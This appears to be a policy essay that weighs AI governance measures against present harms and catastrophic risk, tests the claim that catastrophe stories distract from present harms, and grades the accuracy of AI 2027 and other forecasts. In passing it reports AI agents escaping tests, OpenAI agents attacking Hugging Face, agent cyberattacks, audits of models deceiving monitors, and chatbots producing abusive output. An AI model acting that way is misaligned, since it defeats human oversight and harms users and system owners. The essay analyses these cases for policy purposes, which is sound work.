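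*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different problem, which is that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Unless the AI is misaligned, the result therefore seems to be that a small elite is in control, rather than nobody. The essay's guess is that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because gradual harms will be easier to understand as they appear, and people will have better AI to help them respond.

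For most citizens, losing power to an elite would be nearly as bad as losing it to machines. Waiting also makes sense only if people keep the ability to respond, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose it. But the objection does change which remedies look useful, since competition law and wider ownership of capital would do more against an elite than against misaligned AI.

Some remedies could make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that protecting people from economic disruption can shift power to the state. If the government taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone an income, displaced workers could meet their basic needs, but they would rely on officials who no longer needed them.

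Attention to present harms also doesn't automatically lead governments to prepare for later ones. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Iluobe and Selvan regard near-term and structural risks as connected because disinformation, for instance, can weaken oversight and make it easier for a few people to gain power. But when the governments discussed safety, they talked overwhelmingly about near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy and bias. The institutions needed for longer-term risks were largely absent.

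### Same measure, different reasons

The political argument for these measures doesn't depend on any causal chain. Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* that people worried about near-term and long-term AI risks make an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they support the same policy without having to agree on the reasons for it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s. He noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case even though they would never agree on a general theory of the constitution. If they had to settle the theory first, they would decide very few cases. Stix and Maas give another example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

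Stix and Maas think such an agreement is suitable when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They use three historical cases to argue that united experts have more influence:

- **Nanotechnology:** a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing it responsibly.
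- **Recombinant DNA:** biologists worried about altering genes met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared safety standards, which also informed public debate.
- **Missile defence:** American scientists opposed anti-missile systems because they thought these would undermine nuclear deterrence. They agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

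These cases are better evidence for unity in general than for incompletely theorized agreements. The missile-defence scientists, for example, shared a theory of deterrence as well as a policy. Three cases also can't show how often united experts fail.

An agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change. Suppose a consumer group and an AI safety group both support a law on incident reporting, the first because of fraud and the second because of AI agents that escape their tests. They may disagree when officials have to decide whether to publish the reports, since a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. Stix and Maas warn that the partners may not anticipate such a split because they never discussed their reasons.

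Stix and Maas also worry that a quick agreement on one policy could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is a vague agreement, such as one on "responsible AI development", because people then stop arguing about principles but still have no policy. They therefore advise allies to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

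### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a long list of specific measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, wanted policies that would be worth having even if automated AI research never became dangerous. They set five criteria. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
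2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

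| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish how much of their research AI does |
| State capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines for a sudden jump in AI capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | A contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements |
| Resilience | 2 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
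| US lead over China | 7 | Stricter export controls on chips |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

The recommendation on cybersecurity does well against the criteria. IFP wants the government to help defenders use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and to rewrite old code in a language that rules out many common errors. This restricts no one, doesn't penalise cautious companies, and speeds up a useful application of AI. It would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving, because criminals already exploit these flaws. Only the fifth criterion is difficult, because IFP also proposes that internet, cloud and financial companies pool their data to track attackers, and a system with data on so much traffic would need strict limits on who could search it.

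The recommendation on chip exports is a weaker example of a measure that helps on both horizons. IFP estimates that the US has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power each can use, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips. Blocking those routes and restricting chip-making equipment could raise the usable advantage well above a hundredfold and add several months to America's lead of about eight months. American companies could then spend more time on safety.

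But export controls are low-regret mainly for someone who already wants the US to stay ahead. They also stop Chinese hospitals and banks from getting chips, which is hard to reconcile with targeting only dangerous development. IFP replies that chips are scarce, so every one sold to China is one fewer for American users. Even so, if automated research never became dangerous, the US would have given up sales and annoyed a government that IFP also wants it to cooperate with. And American companies might use a longer lead to race ahead instead of slowing down.

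The list also serves fewer people than its title might suggest. The first criterion excludes most of what critical AI scholars care about, such as biased hiring tools, which do serious harm but aren't part of a dangerous research programme. IFP looked for measures that would be useful even if its long-term fears were wrong, which is easier than finding measures that everyone worried about AI would want.

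### Six measures compared

Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection can help on both horizons if legislators write the laws broadly enough. A pause, compute thresholds and limits on open weights mostly address later dangers, and some of them have drawbacks today.

| Measure | Present harms | Later catastrophe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps if the law covers ordinary victims | Helps | Misses incidents nobody detects |
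| Outside audits | Help | Help | Each kind of harm needs its own audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps | Depends on people inside the company |
| Limits on open weights | Mixed | Help for a few months | Concentrate power |
| Compute thresholds | Little effect | Help, but go out of date | Ignore small, harmful systems |
| Pause | Little effect | Could help a lot | Delays useful AI |

American laws on incident reporting mostly concern catastrophes, even though reporting looks like an easy point of agreement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but IFP notes that neither law would have made OpenAI disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only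 internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover cases where an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that recent transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research, a gap this bill would fill.

None of this would do much to help Mobley, the job applicant who sued Workday. The EU's AI Act comes closer to serving both horizons because it counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, along with deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlawful discrimination by hiring software could therefore qualify. An American law that defined serious incidents as broadly would be a better basis for an alliance between critical scholars and people who fear loss of control.

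Outside audits can also help on both horizons, though a single audit rarely does both. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each racial group and each sex, then divides each share by the share for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 20% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the most favoured group, the score for Black applicants is 0.5. The law doesn't require the same test for age or disability, which are two of the grounds for Mobley's complaint.

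An audit for loss of control would instead test whether a model can deceive its monitors or escape a secure environment. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit. A law that only required "independent audits" might appeal to both camps without giving either what it wants, because companies could choose the cheaper kind of audit.

Whistleblower protection probably has the strongest case for helping on both horizons. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of security flaws, violations of law, and dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It could protect an engineer who reported illegal discrimination or a model that escaped its controls, so the two camps could both support it without agreeing on which was worse. *Radical Optionality* lists such protection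 among the steps that governments can take without creating significant barriers to innovation. Whistleblower protection may become less useful as AI takes over more research, since fewer employees will be there to notice problems.

The two horizons conflict most over limits on open weights. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a release that helps someone make a biological weapon is irreversible. Limits might also reduce some present harms, such as fraud with downloaded voice-cloning tools. But American limits alone would gain very little time. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, known for its hacking ability, by the end of 2026.

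A limit on open weights would make universities, small companies and poorer countries depend more on a few suppliers. Iluobe and Selvan count this dependence, along with concentrated power, among the structural risks that African governments neglect. The limit could therefore make a decisive catastrophe a little less likely and an accumulative one more likely. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course by exempting open models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk".

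Compute thresholds determine which companies must follow a rule. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> pose a systemic risk. Thresholds this high spare start-ups the expense that worries Sacks, but they don't cover hiring software and voice-cloning tools, which can do harm with far less computing power.

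Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. IFP reports that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026 would take 10<sup>25</sup> in 2027 and 10<sup>24</sup> in 2028. The EU's lower threshold would cover such a model for only about a year longer than California's. Legislators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and each reduction would bring in more companies whose models may be harmless.

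If governments could enforce a pause, it would do the most to prevent a catastrophe from future models but very little about existing harms. For example, Workday's software would go on screening job applicants. A pause would also cause the delay that accelerationists object to, and it might preserve the lead of today's top companies.

The version with the most political support in the US is a moratorium on new data centres. New York has paused permits for the largest ones, fourteen states are considering statewide moratoriums, and several senators have proposed national ones. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction could both vote for a moratorium, so it is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The agreement is likely to be fragile, because a company that builds in another country instead would satisfy the person worried about bills but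 leave the person worried about extinction with almost no gain.

A moratorium could even have the opposite of its intended effect, because a company short of chips might protect its research and raise prices for its users. IFP says that leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. It would prefer what it calls "pacing", in which companies that reached an agreed danger threshold would move chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work and ordinary customers. Other countries would need a way to check that companies had moved the chips, and IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

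## Do stories of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Many critical AI scholars say that stories of catastrophe draw attention away from documented harms. If they are right, people and institutions do less about present harms than they would without the stories. Increases in worry about extinction or in funding for superintelligence research aren't enough to prove this, because attention to present harms might have grown at the same time.

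Stories of AI catastrophe could draw public concern, money and staff, or legislators' time away from present harms. Voters can start worrying about extinction and still worry about fraud. A foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups, though it may find more money, and a committee can't spend the same hour on both superintelligence and biased hiring software. A finding about voters' concerns is therefore fairly weak evidence of how committees spend their time.

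### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

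Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated whether AI could cause each outcome. In May they rated how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in June they answered all three questions. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed their answers, compared with the control group. The adjusted *p* is roughly the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

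| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
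| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people a little more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't reliably lower any rating of immediate harm, and in February they raised one. The fall of 0.42 in May only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and on its own would make the distraction claim look plausible. It didn't recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The June participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

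This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about months of alarming coverage, because each participant read the headlines once. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers, since they could rate both a nine. And the control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page a catastrophe story may replace one about fraud. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

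Stories about the future may widen the range of harms people notice. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read speculative stories, people who read and discussed them, and a control group. Nearly four-fifths of the harms the control group named fell under health, loss of a service or benefit, and privacy. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety, was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 with stories, and 3.7 with stories and discussion, which is equivalent to about five, eight, and thirteen equally common kinds of harm. The stories were about medical software rather than catastrophe, so the results show only that speculation needn't narrow people's attention.

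### Which stories persuade people

Campaigners want to know which story will get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

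Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last overall. People aged 18 to 24 put existential risk slightly higher, at fourth of the six. Participants had to choose between messages, unlike in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, but the method measures only how the messages compare with one another, not whether they lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

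The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and recommend talking about jobs and children partly because doing so could build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of catastrophe will lead to more talk about present harms.

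Another experiment suggests that whether a story has a person in it matters more than whether the harm is present or future. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia one short story each about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and half described the problem with statistics. Every story raised concern about AI, but those that followed a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one about something that hadn't happened.

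Both experiments measure what persuades people, not how dangerous each risk is. A story about one man poisoned with a nerve agent can frighten people more than a table of fraud losses, even if nerve agents are the smaller risk.

### What newspapers covered

Catastrophe stories could crowd out others in the press only if they took up a lot of space. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected online articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and sort those effects into seven categories.

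Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37% of the American articles and 45% of the South African ones. Misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31% in the US to 39% in Australia. The category that includes extinction, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", was highest in Israel (21%) and the US (20%). Much of that coverage must concern ordinary unreliable software, so loss-of-control stories probably made up less than a fifth of the total. Within this category, right-leaning American outlets tended to run stories about annihilation or loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to cover systems that don't work properly.

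The sample excludes paywalled articles and pools nearly three years of coverage, so it can't show whether other coverage fell when catastrophe coverage rose. An analysis posted online in late 2023 examined one such surge, in the spring of that year, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction. The analysis compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and for people and groups who work on those harms, allowing for general interest in AI.

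Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Several prominent critics of catastrophe stories also gained Twitter followers faster than before. The writer, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak. The search estimates are valid only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news.

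### Money and staff

Work on catastrophic risks has received large sums. Thorstad writes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received over $600 million in 2024. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, says the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI alignment research.

Money for present harms has grown too. The 2023 analysis found that the Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year, $1 million grant in 2021 and a two-year, $1.1 million grant in August 2023, after the surge, which raised its support from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, would spend $500 million over five years on giving people a stake in AI's future. The coalition has been slower to hand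 the money out. Its first grants, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*, come to less than 4% of the pledge.

These totals count different things over different periods, so their ratios are meaningless. They still make it hard to argue that catastrophe stories deprived work on present harms of funds. The donors are also largely different, and there is little reason to think Open Philanthropy's alignment money would otherwise have gone to DAIR. DAIR might still have received even more without the stories.

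Work on catastrophic risks seems more likely to draw staff than money away from present harms. Foundations can increase their budgets within a year, but few people can test an advanced AI model, and someone who spends a month testing whether it deceives its operators can't spend that month testing whether it discriminates against Black applicants. The funding totals don't measure how often this happens.

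### Legislators' time

Some legislators share the critics' worry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was a recent example, as three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international and national bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

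Laws and official documents look different. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. These are some of their counts:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
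| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fraud gets four times as many mentions as rogue AI (AI that turns against people), and discrimination gets more than twice as many. Catastrophe gets many more mentions if it also includes weapons and dangerous capabilities, each of which is mentioned more often than discrimination. Inequality and worse jobs, which already harm many people, get about as little attention as rogue AI. Critics are therefore right that Washington neglects some present harms, but these figures don't show that stories about rogue AI are the reason.

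State legislatures have paid even less attention to catastrophe. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new state laws on AI in 2025, of which 67 dealt with deepfakes and two with the safety of the most advanced models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 more by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. Only Illinois was close to passing a broad law on the most advanced models.

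Brennen also reports a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, which looks more like crowding out. Colorado, for example, heavily cut back its 2024 law. But catastrophe stories are a poor explanation, since the states hardly legislated on catastrophe either. Brennen suspects that federal pressure shaped the year's laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but named child safety and data centres among the areas to leave alone, and states passed many laws on both.

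Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises and find it largely unsupported. They cite California's governor, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example shows which bills became law, but legislators still spent time drafting and debating the one he vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing about existential risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are no more neutral than the critics.

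### Do present harms hide larger risks?

Present harms could also draw attention away from catastrophe. Officials who think of AI risk as a list of complaints may overlook a danger that nobody has complained about yet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes roughly this argument, that existing rules deal piecemeal with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination and leave out the existential threat.

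The state committees that advise on AI legislation are the clearest case. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports these committees had published. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, while fewer than one in five mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, though 48% of the research papers used for comparison discussed that risk.

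Concern about present harms may not have caused the omission. Many of the committees wanted to attract business and improve public services, and their reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than any of its risks. Their members may also have thought that the federal government should handle rogue AI. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test whether attention to present harms distracts the public from catastrophic risks, since one group read only about immediate dangers, but their article covers only whether catastrophe headlines distract from present harms.

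### A study that would settle it

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that catastrophe stories simply distract individuals from present harms, but leave open whether the stories affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. To settle that question, researchers would have to record what institutions did before and after a surge in catastrophe coverage, such as the one in September 2026.

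Researchers could start by measuring how many minutes each committee spent on fraud, discrimination and loss of control in its hearings. They could use Hung and colleagues' categories, and those documents provide a baseline because they stop eight months before the surge. Time is a better measure than the number of documents, because a document count gives a bill that mentions a risk in one sentence the same weight as one that took a month of hearings.

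The researchers would also need a comparison. Suppose a committee in a country with heavy catastrophe coverage spent 30 hours on present harms in the six months before the surge and 32 in the six months after, while its total time on AI rose from 40 hours to 60. A critic might call this distraction because the share spent on present harms fell from 75% to 53%, even though the hours rose. Now suppose a similar committee in a country where the press largely ignored the surge went from 30 hours on present harms to 38. If the first committee's hours would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the catastrophe stories kept it from spending about six more hours on present harms. The researchers could identify countries with heavy coverage using the method that Allaham and colleagues used to classify news.

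American committees would be hard to use as evidence on their own, because most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July and the midterm elections followed in November. Researchers would have to compare the same months in earlier election years, or rely more on other countries. They should also state in advance how large a drop would count as distraction, so that neither camp can choose the threshold afterwards. Effects on money and staff would take longer to test. Most governments set budgets once a year, so in many countries the first budget drawn up entirely after the surge will be for 2028.

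## Are detailed AI scenarios accurate enough to plan on?

Even if catastrophe stories don't distract from present harms, a government could still waste money by planning around one that turns out to be wrong. Long stories rarely come true in full. If a story has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

Most people don't notice that a story becomes less likely as details are added. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because any year with both events includes the suspension.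 Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

They also described a habit that helps explain it, called the simulation heuristic. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it. An invasion provides a reason for the diplomatic break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Similarly, a writer who explains why an AI company's leaders vote to carry on makes that vote easier for the reader to imagine.

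The 11% figure is too low if the steps share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance of happening if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the whole story has a chance of about 31%, which is nearly three times as high but still makes the story unlikely to come true.

A planner can reply that a policy seldom needs the whole story to come true. If it depends on only three of the ten independent steps, it has about a 51% chance of being useful. Other stories may contain the same three steps, which raises the chance further. Tools for verifying an AI treaty, for example, would be useful under Plan A's deal in 2029, a similar deal in 2035, or MIRI's halt, even if the predictions about Agent-4 are wrong.

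This is a good reply when people who disagree with each other write stories with the same feature, but it is weaker when one team writes all the stories. For instance, both of the AI Futures Project's big scenarios include a US–China race, which may only show that the group believes in it. The reply works better for AI agents that attack computer systems, because they also appear in the British government's scenarios and some real agents carried out such attacks in July 2026.

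### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group made *AI 2027* unusually easy to check. They stated that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they filled the scenario with numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, put progress on those numbers at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the predictions:

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
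|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

To compute the pace, the group divides how fast each quantity moved by how fast it moved in the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule. If the scenario reaches a milestone after six months and the world takes twelve, the pace is 0.5. The result depends heavily on the starting point. The best SWE-bench score was already 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, even though it ended up fairly close to the scenario's figure.

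The 15 scores have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers less informative than what AI can do. The group therefore averaged the scores within each category before combining the categories, which gave an overall score of 58–66%, depending on whether it used means or medians.

This choice moves the story's dates by about a year. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the two events come 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, they come in mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group's own adjusted estimate was later than either, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because the group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

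One measurement received two grades, depending on which forecast it was compared with. METR estimates AI's coding "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

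In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall figure to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 computing figures. Because the February and August grades cover different sets of predictions, the increase doesn't prove that AI sped up.

The group is grading its own work, so it could be generous where a prediction is vague. For example, the scenario predicted no incidents by late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Then Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group lists this as a possible counterexample, but notes that a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoke, and that Grok was partly provoked. However, the group also chose the averaging method that made it look worse.

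In an outside comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But Todd takes the 70–90% figure from the group itself, so he doesn't confirm it independently.

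### The number the plot depends on

The story's speed depends most on "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes the work of developing AI. The AI Futures Project's forecast of uplift scored badly because the group had set its starting level too high. It explained to a reader that it had published before METR released an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The group then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Uplift had still grown by late 2025, but only to about the level the group had originally estimated for that spring.

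It is still hard to tell how much AI currently speeds up AI research. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast, which is probably an exaggeration. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo settles on a factor of two. These estimates cover only coding, and the speed-up for AI research as a whole is presumably smaller. Accurate predictions of revenue or benchmark scores can't fill this gap, because a company can earn a lot from AI that helps accountants without its own research becoming much faster.

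### Technical and political predictions

The scenario's predictions about governments and the public have done worse than most of its technical ones. It predicted that in mid-2026 China's leaders would merge the country's AI projects into one national effort and make computing power a priority. By August the group had seen no sign of this, though it admits it has no special expertise on China. The scenario's technical predictions about China look better. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and a broad index of capabilities suggests the gap is about four months.

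The group's least accurate prediction was that public concern about AI would rise. The survey it used showed no increase, but the group now wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, since people plainly talk about AI much more than they did. Kokotajlo has similarly acknowledged that AI propaganda proved less effective than he had feared in his 2021 scenario.

These are only a handful of cases, all from the same circle of forecasters, so they can't establish that politics is always harder to predict. But they are a reason for planners to be careful with any policy that works only if a government behaves as it does in the story. A cap on training relies on the technical claim that computing power drives dangerous abilities and the political claim that rival governments will accept or tolerate the cap. Officials can't use evidence for the technical claim to support the political one.

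Officials could therefore keep a scenario's technical events and vary what the governments do. They might test Plan A against a China with one national AI project, which gives American negotiators a single counterpart, and then against a China with several competing companies, which inspectors would have to visit separately. They should also vary how far ahead the leading company is. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for three months and stay ahead, but if its rivals are at most two months behind, a policy of asking it to slow down needs some way to bind them too.

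### How other forecasters did

The same split between benchmarks and social effects appears in a larger group of forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

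| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
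| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The participants were mostly early in their careers and expected a lot from AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The participants still underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later, so accurate benchmark predictions are weak evidence for either group's long-term view. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, but the questions had numerical answers, which left less room for favourable grading.

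In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the US government would take over the project of building it. A scorecard at the two-year mark rates three of eight predictions as on track (including growth in computing power and investment), one as wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle found his overall trend in computing power and algorithms roughly right, although individual models could be about three times above or below it.

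Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction was that open models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret, but in mid-2026 open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best. This matters more than one mistake in eight suggests, because his advice to lock down the laboratories relied on that prediction. If rivals can download something nearly as good within months, secrecy delays them but doesn't deny them the technology. Whether he was wrong does depend on how one reads him. The very best models have stayed closed, and a commenter on the scorecard thought the gap was still large enough to sustain an arms race.

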